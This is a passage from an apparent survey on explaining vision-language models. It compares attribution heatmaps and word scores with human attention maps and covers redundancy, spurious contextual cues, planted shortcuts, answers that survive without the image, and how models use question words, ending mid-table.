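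Kang and colleagues warn that blocking attention can itself change the answer, because the model was never trained with attention blocked. Blocking random tokens for comparison helps, as does moving the activity to an added token. If deleting the activity has an effect but moving it does not, as in OpenCLIP, the model needs the activity but not at that position. The result can also depend on where in the model a token is removed, since the token may matter in the image encoder but not in the language part.

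Jiang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on patches that did matter. They used photos of objects with a misleading word written on them, and the word made CLIP choose the wrong label 50.5% of the time. Painting over the word reduced this to 7.6%, and leaving the word visible but moving the high-norm tokens onto it reduced it to 7.5%. Since high-norm tokens attract attention wherever they are, an attention map of the altered model would probably be brightest on a word that had little effect on the label.

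## When the model relies on regions people would not choose

Sometimes a heatmap highlights a region that nobody would have marked, but changing that region changes the answer, so the heatmap is right about the model. The region may be good evidence that people overlooked, such as the colour of a clay court. It may also be context that often appears alongside the right answer without establishing it, such as a street when the question is whether there is a fire hydrant. Sometimes the answer hardly depends on the image, and the brightest region is only the largest of several very small influences.

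### Other valid evidence

The clay court is one of two examples in which Shen found a clear mismatch and the model answered correctly. The other is a photo of people rowing, with the question "Are they going forward or backward?" People mostly marked the body of the boat, while the heatmap was brightest on the oars and the splash. The model answered "backward". The oars are arguably better evidence, since the hull may look much the same whichever way the boat is moving.

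However, the model also gave reasons in both replies, citing the orange surface and lines of the court in one and the direction of the oars and the splash in the other. GLIMPSE explains the whole response, so some of the brightness may come from the words "orange surface" and "oars" rather than "clay" and "backward". The people who marked the photos did not have to account for these reasons. Scoring only the token "clay" would separate the answer from the reasons, and recolouring the court would test whether the answer depends on the surface. Shen's examples include neither check, so they show only that the model could have used other valid evidence.

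### When the player or the court lines would be enough

Suppose the model can recognise tennis from either the player or the court lines alone. Its confidence in "tennis" is 0 when both regions are hidden and 1 otherwise. Hiding one region at a time shows that neither is necessary, while restoring just one after hiding both shows that either is sufficient. The Shapley value of each region is 0.5. A person asked to mark the evidence for "tennis" marks only the player, because the player is enough.

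These four reports are all consistent with the same model, even though they sound contradictory. The person's map correctly marks one sufficient region, but it is an incomplete description of the model, which would still answer "tennis" without the player. *MinShap* (2026) states that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known, because it contributes when some of the others are missing.

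Shapley values also hide something here. They would be 0.5 and 0.5 if the model needed both regions, or if each region simply added half of the confidence. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, avoid this by keeping a separate score for the interaction. They apply it to the image and the text, but it works for any two parts. For the player $P$ and the lines $L$,

$$\Phi_{PL} = f(P, L) - f(P) - f(L) + f(\varnothing)$$

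where $f$ is the confidence when only the listed regions are visible.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence when one region is hidden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Confidence with one region alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each region | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A negative interaction means the regions can replace each other, and a positive one means the model needs them together. With more than two regions, a researcher would have to calculate many such scores, which is probably one reason heatmaps leave them out.

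The search method of Chen and colleagues scores a region by adding how well it supports the answer on its own to how much hiding it lowers support for the answer. When either region is enough for the model to answer, the player scores 1 + 0 = 1, while the player and the lines together score 1 + 1 = 2. The search would therefore mark both regions, which differs from the person's choice, but its heatmap would look the same for a model that needed both.

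Image models differ in how much redundancy they have. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found that traditional convolutional networks tend to have several small sets of image parts that are each enough for a confident prediction, while most transformers combine more parts. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing et al.) reports a similar contrast in example heatmaps from generative models. LLaVA-OneVision tended to use specific regions, while Cambrian, which combines several image encoders, tended to use more of the scene.

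Redundancy also makes a single heatmap a poor guide to what a model will do. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which users predicted how a classifier would behave when part of an image was hidden. Each image had several regions that were each sufficient for the classification. Grad-CAM and a heatmap from an optimisation search didn't help significantly, and users did slightly worse with them than with no explanation. A diagram showing several of these regions, and the effect of removing patches from each, raised accuracy from 57% to 86%.

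### Correlated context

Court lines are part of a tennis court, but a model can also rely on background that isn't part of the object, such as the street around a fire hydrant. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) report in *SpurLens* that Llama-3.2 recognised hydrants in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of photos with unusual surroundings, such as a warehouse. In photos without a hydrant, the model was seven times as likely to report one when the photo showed a street.

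To find such cues automatically, Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 list things that often appear near an object. An object detector then ranked photos by how clearly each thing was present. The researchers asked the models, in three different wordings, whether the object was in the photo, and compared the answers for photos at the two ends of the ranking. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over object types.

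| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Models usually recognise the object without the cue, so they don't rely on context alone. The figures describe strong cases, because the researchers tested up to 32 candidate cues for each object and kept the one with the largest gap. They compared the gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance didn't explain them. Other differences between the photos are harder to rule out. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden.

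Some of the reliance on context arises before the language model is involved. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of an encoder's patch features. On a set of images with strong contextual cues, these classifiers had about the same gap as Qwen2-VL, around 6 percentage points. Naming the most misleading cue in the prompt didn't remove the gap.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested cues with generated images, which comes closer to changing only the cue. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. In one, a person holding an umbrella led the model to answer that it was raining despite visible sunlight. For each candidate cue, they generated ten images with it and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a cue only if its presence lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at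 least 30 percentage points, which left 124 cues.

On the original 124 questions, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, although random guessing would give 41%. On other questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o's 15% is low because of how the question set was built, but the other models also fell below chance. A model that couldn't interpret the photo should score close to chance, so the cues probably drew the models towards particular wrong answers.

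Context can also help a model answer correctly. Umbrellas usually mean rain, so a model that ignores them loses useful information. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with misleading cues, its accuracy on cues it had not seen in training rose from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

Background can also lead a model to answer from what it already knows about a familiar subject. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on counting questions about altered pictures, such as a changed version of the EU flag. Removing or replacing the background raised average accuracy by 21 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the background helps the models recognise the subject, and they then give the usual number. Removing the background may also make the parts easier to pick out, which could account for some of the gain.

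### Shortcuts that researchers planted

Researchers can't be sure which cue a model uses in ordinary photos, but they can be more certain if they plant one during training. Hasić and colleagues did this with classifiers built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In a set of handwritten digits, a 3-by-3-pixel marker in the corner indicated the digit 0. In a set of chest X-rays, a hospital's stamp indicated an abnormal result. When the rest of the input contradicted the planted cue, the classifiers followed the marker in 83% of cases and the stamp in 97%.

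The researchers kept the cases where the prediction followed the shortcut and compared each method's highlighted region with the shortcut's true location. Their own method, counterfactual modality attribution, uses image and text generators to search for small, plausible edits that change the prediction, then marks the edited parts. The scores below are intersection over union.

| Method | Corner marker | Hospital stamp |
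|---|---|---|
| Input values multiplied by gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chen and colleagues' search | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MultiViz | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 0.97 | 0.84 |

A person asked to pick out the important region in an image of a 7 with a marker in the corner would choose the 7. A heatmap that highlighted the 7 would agree with the person but be wrong about this classifier, which relies on the marker.

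The existing methods may have been somewhat better than their scores suggest, because a heatmap can peak on a tiny marker and still get a low intersection over union if it spreads slightly beyond it. The classifiers chose from fixed categories instead of writing answers. Hasić and colleagues point out that evidence from planted shortcuts may not apply to natural ones, and that the search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input.

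*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simpler demonstration of how a shortcut can make a heatmap highlight an empty region. A small image classifier was trained with a white square in the top-left corner of every car image but no cat image. On test images with the square, the peak of the heatmap fell inside it 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the peak still fell in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient map and 92% for Grad-CAM. One possible reason is that the missing square is itself evidence for "cat". If so, the heatmap is right to mark the corner, even though a person would see nothing important there.

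### Answers that survive without the image

To measure how much generative models relied on the image, Xing and colleagues blurred it completely and recalculated the probability of the original answer. They used three sets of questions that other researchers had designed to test visual understanding. The table gives the percentage of answers that lost less than 30% of their probability.

| Question set | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Cambrian |
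|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 25.3 | 16.3 | 3.3 |
| CV-Bench | 8.9 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| MMStar | 7.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, another 16.3% of answers lost between 30% and 70%. Most answers therefore depended heavily on the image, but for a quarter of all answers, a heatmap would have had little to explain. The heatmap would still have had a brightest region, but a reader would learn almost nothing about how the model reached its answer by comparing that region with a human map.

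The model may still have used the sharp image in these cases. Blurring shows only that the details were unnecessary, and the image and the question may each have been enough, just as the player and the court lines were. A completely blurred photo may also retain broad areas of colour, which could be all the model needed.

Newer models can also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Part of this accuracy comes from correct guesses on multiple-choice questions, and more presumably comes from wording and patterns in the benchmarks. The models often described details of the missing image. These descriptions looked no different from those they gave when an image was present, so readers can't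 tell from a model's explanation whether it used the image.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image and treats the result only as a proxy for whether the model used the image, which seems right. A researcher comparing model scores with human maps can at least exclude questions whose answers stay the same when the image is blurred, as Xing and colleagues did before their other tests.

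### The right region and the wrong answer

For 100 questions, Xing and colleagues also judged by eye whether each model's answer was correct and whether its heatmap highlighted a plausible region. They found all four combinations, including correct answers with implausible heatmaps and wrong answers with plausible ones.

| | Plausible region | Implausible region |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Common for questions about the whole scene | Frequent for Cambrian on counting questions |
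| **Wrong answer** | Frequent for spatial and reasoning questions | LLaVA-OneVision highlights a flower's pistil, not its petals, and answers "yellow" |

LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible heatmaps than LLaVA-1.5 on most types of question, but it wasn't always more accurate. The differences between types are uncertain because only 100 questions were divided among five types, and the judgments of plausibility were subjective. Some of the implausible regions may be errors of the adapted iGOS++ method that produced the heatmaps.

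In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) compared models' attention when they answered correctly and when they answered wrongly. The questions were about text in photos, and a box marked the text that contained the answer. The researchers divided the model's attention for each question by its attention when the prompt asked only for a general description, which should reduce the effect of patches that attract attention whatever the prompt. They then compared attention inside the box with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere. In most layers of the four models, the correct box received more attention than average, by about the same amount whether the model answered correctly or not.

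The researchers then gave the models an enlarged crop of the correct box along with the original photo. The table shows the accuracy for answers that took up less than 0.5% of the image.

| Model | Photo only | Photo and crop |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models could find the text but couldn't make out its details. The crop alone doesn't establish this, because it shows the model where to look as well as enlarging the text. The attention results make their explanation more likely, at least for the models whose attention they could measure.

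In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in several families of models. Deeper layers gave more attention to the regions people had marked as evidence, even when the answer was wrong. They suggest that the language model's learned associations can override the image, or that the model fails to use information available to it. In one of their examples, the model connected the brand "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text.

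They also used the attention maps to darken the rest of the photo, which raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. But technical problems led them to use attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL for the four LLaVA and InternVL models, so the improvements in those models, including the largest of 11.1 points, don't show that their own attention had found the evidence. The four Qwen and Gemma models used maps from their own families and improved by an average of 5.5 points, which better supports that claim.

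"Seeing" overstates any of these results, because the researchers measured attention, which doesn't establish that the content of the region influenced the answer. Liu and colleagues also selected the layers that best matched human boxes on a small set of examples. The studies do show that a map can agree with people while the answer is wrong, so agreement on where the evidence is doesn't mean that the model interpreted it correctly.

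In counting tasks, attention did differ between right and wrong answers. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) tested 16 models on pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Most wrong answers gave the usual number, and the models attended less to the counted parts when they made this mistake. Wrong answers in the text-reading task did not show this drop in attention, perhaps because a model can rarely guess what a particular sign says but can guess a rabbit's number of ears without inspecting them.

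An unexpected region highlighted in a heatmap may not explain a model's mistake. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked which sex used a restroom and answered that it was for both. The correct answer was "male", because of the urinals. The heatmap was brightest on the sinks, and Shen attributes the mistake to that focus. But the model's answer mentions urinals, so it may have recognised them and drawn the wrong conclusion.

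### Human maps tested as attributions

Shen's deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL, in which the human maps beat GLIMPSE's heatmaps, suggest that models do not usually rely on different regions from people, despite the examples so far. The human maps scored better than all six methods whether the tests covered the top 5%, 15% or 30% of patches. The table includes the two best methods at 30%.

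| Map | Deletion: 5% | 15% | 30% | Insertion: 5% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.852 | 0.707 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.344 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.718 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.276 | 0.424 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.802 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.170 | 0.321 |

If the model had generally relied on regions that people ignored, the human maps should have done badly. The result makes low agreement on VQA-HAT weaker evidence that models and people use different parts of the image. But it is an average, so they may still use different parts of many individual photos. Shen also didn't test optimised masks such as those from iGOS++, which might have done better than the human maps.

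The insertion test may favour the human maps because both the test and the task that produced the maps start with a blurred photo and sharpen parts of it. At 30%, the human maps beat GLIMPSE by 0.078 on insertion but by only 0.028 on deletion.

Redundancy could produce the same pattern. In the tennis example, a map that marks only the player scores perfectly on insertion, because restoring the player immediately brings back the answer. It scores poorly on deletion, because the model stays confident until the court lines disappear too. A high insertion score for a human map therefore shows that the marked region is enough for the model to reach its answer, but not that the model relied on that region alone, or even mainly, when it saw the whole photo.

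The shape of the maps may also matter. A map averaged over at least three people is likely to be smooth, so its top patches tend to form connected pieces of the photo. When a heatmap has scattered peaks, restoring its top patches leaves isolated squares surrounded by blur. These may be harder for the model to interpret, even if they contain the right evidence.

Altered inputs can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the missing evidence. When Hosseini and colleagues removed the tokens of an object from COCO photos, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of photos with a strong contextual cue and 15.1% of those without one. For ordinary photos that had never contained the object, the figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. The researchers attribute the higher rates to the unfamiliar inputs, though the gap may also have revealed the object's outline. In either case, a deletion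 test would underestimate how much the object mattered, because the model kept answering "yes" after the object was removed. Qwen2-VL also reported objects in 5.5% of tests with a completely black image, while LLaVA-1.6 never did.

A useful control would be to run the same tests with human maps from other photos. These would be just as smooth and similarly biased towards the centre, but would have no connection to the question. If they scored nearly as well as the correct maps, the human maps' advantage would come mostly from their shape and position. The tests could also replace regions with realistic content, in addition to blurring them, to see whether the human maps still score higher.

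## Why word scores differ from the words people consider important

Models' scores for image regions usually agree with human maps at least a little, but for the words of a question, the agreement can be close to zero or even negative. Some of this gap comes from using reading time as the human measure, because how long people spend reading a word is a poor guide to how much it matters. Models also use question marks, end markers and words like "is" in ways that readers don't, and some models can answer without most of the question.

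### Reading times, highlights and ratings

Researchers measure word importance by tracking readers' eyes, having people highlight the words that support an answer, or having them rate every word. *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018) uses a scale from 0 (not important at all to the meaning of the utterance) to 1 (very important). It bases importance on meaning rather than eye fixations, which also vary with a word's length and predictability.

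These records can differ a lot for the same text. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they read 90 short texts. They told readers to expect polite tweets, for example, and occasionally inserted an impolite one. Readers should then spend longer on the words that made it impolite. Other people had already highlighted the words that conveyed the tone.

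Word length was the strongest predictor of reading time (t = 31.9, where t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error). Rarer words also took longer to read (t = −18.2 for word frequency). An unexpected tone, which the experiment was designed to measure, had a t of only 2.4, partly because few of the texts had one. In "Thank you for your kind comment", people highlighted "thank you", but readers looked longer at "your kind comment".

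De Langis and Kang also scored the words with integrated gradients, using a text classifier. They then compared the words that scored above the median on each measure. The overlap between gaze and either of the other two measures was 0.26 to 0.31 (intersection over union), and the overlap of all three was 0.05 to 0.06. Random halves of the words would overlap by about 0.33 and 0.14, respectively. The sets may not have been exact halves, because many words have the same highlighting score, but most correlations between the measures were also close to zero.

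Gaze is especially uninformative about short words. A reader takes in about 21 characters around each fixation and often skips words such as "is". De Langis and Kang therefore joined each of these words to the nearest content word, so their gaze data has no separate score for "is" that could be compared with a model's high score for it.

What people highlight also depends on the task. In the three text collections used in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), people highlighted about 7% of the words in film reviews, 19% in pairs of sentences and 49% in tweets. Atanasova and colleagues scored attribution methods partly by their agreement with these highlights. They assumed that agreement would make explanations easier for users to understand, but warned that it doesn't necessarily mean the scores explain the model's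 predictions.

### Gaze on questions in VQA-MHUG

For VQA-MHUG, Sood and colleagues recorded people's gaze on questions as well as photos, which earlier visual question answering datasets had not included. They chose questions that are easy for people but difficult for models, and balanced them across 12 types of reasoning.

They compared the gaze data with the attention weights of five models that placed first or second in an annual question-answering competition between 2017 and 2020. They trained each model 12 times and used the nine most accurate versions. The table gives the average rank correlation between attention and gaze.

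| Model | Accuracy | Agreement on the image | Agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, image divided into a grid | 70.2% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
| MCAN, image divided into object regions | 67.2% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.0% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.9% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.1% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The image scores overstate how closely the models match human judgments. A plain central spot scored 0.473, so much of the agreement on images may come from centre bias. Questions have no comparable pattern that would raise every model's score.

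The photo appeared only after the question, so people's gaze on the words shows how they read the question before they could use it to search the photo. Only eight of the 49 participants were native English speakers, so participants may have spent more time on unfamiliar words.

The models' weights also come from different stages of processing. Pythia and MFB, the two models with positive agreement, weight the words before combining them with the image. In MCAN, the words exchange information over several layers before the model applies the weights that Sood and colleagues extracted. A large weight on "is" could therefore bring in information that came from "sport". With only five models, this pattern may be a coincidence.

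### Why agreement on words predicted correct answers

Sood and colleagues then tested whether a model was more likely to answer a question correctly when its attention agreed with people's gaze on that question. They used a regression for ordered scores, because an answer gets more credit when more people gave it. In its standard form, with $\rho_T$ for agreement on the text and $\rho_I$ for agreement on the image, the regression is

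$$\log\frac{P(\text{score} \ge k)}{P(\text{score} < k)} = c_k + b_T\,\rho_T + b_I\,\rho_I + b_{TI}\,\rho_T\,\rho_I$$

Agreement on the text was a significant predictor for all five models, with absolute t-values between 2.20 and 5.50. Agreement on the image was significant for three: MCAN with a grid (8.32), BAN (3.62) and Pythia (1.83), though Pythia's result would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test.

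Sood and colleagues conclude from this that making models' attention to text more human-like will improve their accuracy. The regression doesn't establish that, because the questions that are easy for a model may also be the ones where its attention is similar to people's. Suppose half the questions are short, with an agreement of 0.4 and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half are long, with an agreement of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. Agreement would predict accuracy across all the questions even if changing the model's attention never changed an answer. The regression has no term for question length or type, so it can't rule this out.

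The comparison between models doesn't support the conclusion either. The two most accurate models had slightly negative agreement with people on the text, while the least accurate model had one of the highest levels of agreement. Such comparisons are also weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways. Still, a model clearly doesn't need human-like attention to words to do relatively well.

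The text coefficient $b_T$ is also hard to interpret alone, because the effect of text agreement in this equation is $b_T + b_{TI}\,\rho_I$. Unless the researchers centred the scores first, $b_T$ is the effect only for questions where image agreement is zero. This matters most for MCAN with a grid, where the combined term was highly significant ($|t| = 8.33$).

Agreement on a single question is also noisy. For two unrelated rankings of six words, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. Such noise usually makes a relationship harder to detect rather than creating one, so the association between human-like attention and accuracy is probably real. To test whether human-like attention causes better answers, researchers would have to change the attention and measure accuracy again.

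### Split words and question marks

Models score tokens, which can be parts of words, whereas people highlight whole words. In an example from *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (Zur, Kreiss and colleagues, 2024), CLIP receives "stratocaster" as "strato" and "caster", and the year 1968 as four separate digits. Suppose that each digit scores 5 and "guitar" scores 15. Adding the digits' scores gives the year 20, which makes it more important than "guitar", but averaging them gives it 5, which makes it less important.

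Researchers either add or average the scores of a word's tokens to get a score for the word. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which compares models' attention with how people read chatbot responses, adds them. De Langis and Kang averaged them for integrated gradients. Adding makes more sense for that method because the token scores are shares of a total. But tokenisers generally split long and rare words into more tokens, so adding tends to raise the scores of words that people also read slowly. This could improve agreement with gaze for reasons unrelated to what the model relies on.

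A researcher can avoid the problem by removing whole words and measuring how the output changes. The result still depends on what replaces each word, because a sentence with a gap may be as unlike the model's training data as a photo with a grey box in it.

In the tennis example, the question mark scored 30, although nobody would highlight it. Tokens in most generative models can draw only on earlier tokens, so "?" is the first token that can contain information about the whole question. Its score may partly reflect information from the word "sport". CLIP similarly represents the whole caption by the features of an end marker. As with high-norm image patches, a high score for such a token doesn't show that the visible symbol matters. Changing "?" to a full stop tests whether the symbol matters, and blocking access to the token tests whether the information stored there does.

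### Function words

Function words such as "is", "of" and "the" can affect a model's output. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) studied a model that answers questions about tables. Deleting all such words from the questions lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%, so giving them no importance would have been wrong for this model.

Shen's GLIMPSE scores the words of the model's answer as well as those of the question, and function words in the answer often score highly. To make the scores easier to read, GLIMPSE can shift some of the score to related content words, for example from "is" to "bird" in "is a bird". Let $R(j,i)$ be how much token $j$ draws on an earlier token $i$, and let $\beta_i$ be the weight of token $i$ in the answer. The share of token $i$'s weight that goes to token $j$, and the new weight of token $j$, are

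$$F_{i \to j} = \frac{R(j,i)}{\sum_{k>i} R(k,i)}, \qquad \beta'_j \propto \beta_j + \lambda_f \sum_{i<j} \beta_i\, F_{i \to j}$$

where $\lambda_f$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shift. GLIMPSE then rescales the new weights to add up to 1.

In an invented example, "is", "a" and "bird" have weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\lambda_f = 1$, "is" passes 80% of its weight to "bird" and 20% to "a", while "a" passes all of its weight to "bird".

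| Token | Original weight | Weight received | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "a" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| "bird" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The formula treats function words and content words the same way. Every token passes weight to later tokens, and the first token can't receive any, so a content word at the start of an answer also loses some of its share.

Shen uses the shifted weights only to display the words and leaves them out of the image heatmap, because function words "carry decisive importance" when a model writes one token at a time and often have clear heatmaps of their own. For example, if a model writes "the cup is on the table", its choice of "on" may depend directly on the photo.

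The shifted scores are probably closer to what people would highlight, but that improvement comes from the display rule. Studies of how well a model's word scores agree with people's highlights should therefore use the original scores. VQA-HAT contains no word data, so Shen's comparison with people covers only the image.

### Answering from a few words of the question

Early question-answering models often ignored much of the question. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016), researchers fed questions to three models a few words at a time. For 40% to 49% of questions, the answer stopped changing after the first half of the words. Dropping question words such as "what" changed the most answers, and dropping pronouns changed the fewest.

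Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to find which words influenced the answers of a visual question answering model with an accuracy of 61.1%. Their baseline was an empty question with the same photo. They left out cases where the empty question produced the same answer, because there was then no change in the answer to attribute to the words.

Words like "what", "how" and "there" often got the highest scores, while nouns often scored very low. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when "symmetrical" was replaced with "spherical", and when the question was changed to "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

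When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. This is less surprising given that it kept 44.3% with no question. They conclude that the model relied largely on the image, but it could also have got some answers right by giving common ones such as "yes". The six words that most often scored highest were "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". The model probably uses these words to select the type of answer, such as a colour, a number or "yes", and can then pick a likely answer of that type for the photo.

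They also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet". The model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Finally, they prefixed the questions with phrases that shouldn't change their meaning.

| Added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
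| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| None | 61.1% |

The first three phrases, which contain words that scored highly, did far more damage than the others. The scores therefore correctly predicted which words would influence the model, although people would have called those words unimportant. In this case the mismatch with human judgment came largely from the model, and changing the attribution method to highlight nouns would have hidden the mismatch.

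### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested a model of the same design by removing the words that seemed to matter least. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ as the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer $y$ when that word is missing:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

One method estimates each word's importance from gradients, removes the least important word and recalculates the scores, repeating this as long as the model's answer stays the same. It also tries removing other low-scoring words to look for the shortest question that gives the same answer.

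Shortening the question "What color is the flower?" to "flower?" didn't change the model's answer, "yellow", and lowered its confidence only from 0.827 to 0.819. The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. The reduction was designed to preserve the model's answers, but people's accuracy fell from 76.1% on full questions to 40.6% on reduced ones. People preferred a reduced question to a random selection of the same number of words 61.6% of the time, so the remaining words weren't entirely arbitrary.

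Input reduction finds one sufficient set of words and gives little information about the others. The model could answer from "flower" alone, but it may have used other words too when it read the full question. "What color" may also have been enough, just as the player and the court lines were each enough for "tennis".

Feng and colleagues attribute the results mainly to overconfidence. The model is never trained to give low confidence on meaningless questions, so its confidence can stay high after the necessary information is removed. In a text-only example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the passage described where two teams had practised. "Broncos" had the lowest score of any word, and the model's confidence stayed high without it, although people could no longer tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues blame the model, not the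 attribution method, because the low score correctly showed that the model did not need the team's name.

The scores were also unstable. In another text-only question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important in one step, after the researchers removed only the lowest-scoring word. A single set of word scores therefore describes how the model behaves near the original question, and may not predict how it behaves once several words are missing.

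To reduce the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues trained the model to spread its probability over many answers when it received a reduced question. The average length of the shortest question rose from 2.3 to 2.9 words, while accuracy on normal questions stayed at about 61.5%. This modest effect shows that some of the strange reductions come from how the model was trained and aren't necessary for its accuracy.

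### How newer models use the question

Some more recent models can also answer without the question when they have answer options to choose from. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) tested six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It blanked out the whole question but left the video and the options. The table gives the accuracy of four models with and without the question on four sets of 50 to 60 questions.

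| Model | EgoSchema | HD-EPIC | MVBench | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56%, 58% | 28%, 15% | 62%, 49% | 27%, 32% |
| LLaVA-Video | 72%, 76% | 35%, 30% | 65%, 58% | 42%, 30% |
| LongVA | 48%, 42% | 35%, 23% | 45%, 43% | 35%, 40% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 70%, 64% | 35%, 28% | 65%, 57% | 48%, 40% |

Each question accounts for about 2 percentage points, so the small differences, including the apparent improvements, may be due to chance. On EgoSchema, blanking out the options lowered accuracy much more than blanking out the question did. LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell from 72% to 14% without the options. The options often reveal what the question is about, so a model can pick the one that best matches the video.

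Pollard and Wray also estimated Shapley values for every word and video frame. In one example, nouns that appeared only in wrong options, such as "hat" and "fence", pushed VideoLLaMA3 towards the right answer, while "bamboo strips", which appeared in every option, pushed it away. A person highlighting the evidence probably wouldn't mark nouns from the wrong options. But those nouns can help a model rule the options out, so the scores may be faithful to how the model chose its answer.

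A model needs the question more when it has no answer options, but it may still handle an important word badly. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) asked multimodal models 670 questions about colours and materials in two versions, once asking whether two things were the same and once asking whether they were different. The two answers contradicted each other for 31.4% of the questions. In those cases, switching between "same" and "different" didn't reverse the answer as it should have, even though people would surely highlight those words.

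Contradictions fell to 3.4% when the models instead described the two things without seeing the question and the answer came from comparing the descriptions. Both answers were then correct for 82.8% of the questions, up from 53.0%. The models could usually identify the colours and materials, so most of the contradictions came from how they handled the question.

Newer models still react to wording that people would consider unimportant. *Promptception* (2025) tested ten models, two of them proprietary, on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, and found that they were sensitive to the phrasing of the instructions.

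None of these tests repeats input reduction on a recent vision-language model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) provides the closest evidence, but it tested text-only models. It removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing the content of the output, and it could remove the most from prompts for the largest models. Worked examples are repetitive, so this result doesn't show that a short question about a photo could lose 65% of its characters without changing the answer.

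### Concrete words and position words in CLIP

CLIP's word scores describe how much each word contributes to the match between a caption and an image. Zhao and colleagues tested several scoring methods by deleting or restoring five words of a caption, in order of importance, and measuring how well CLIP could find the right image. A better method gives lower retrieval performance when words are deleted and higher performance when they are restored.

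| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
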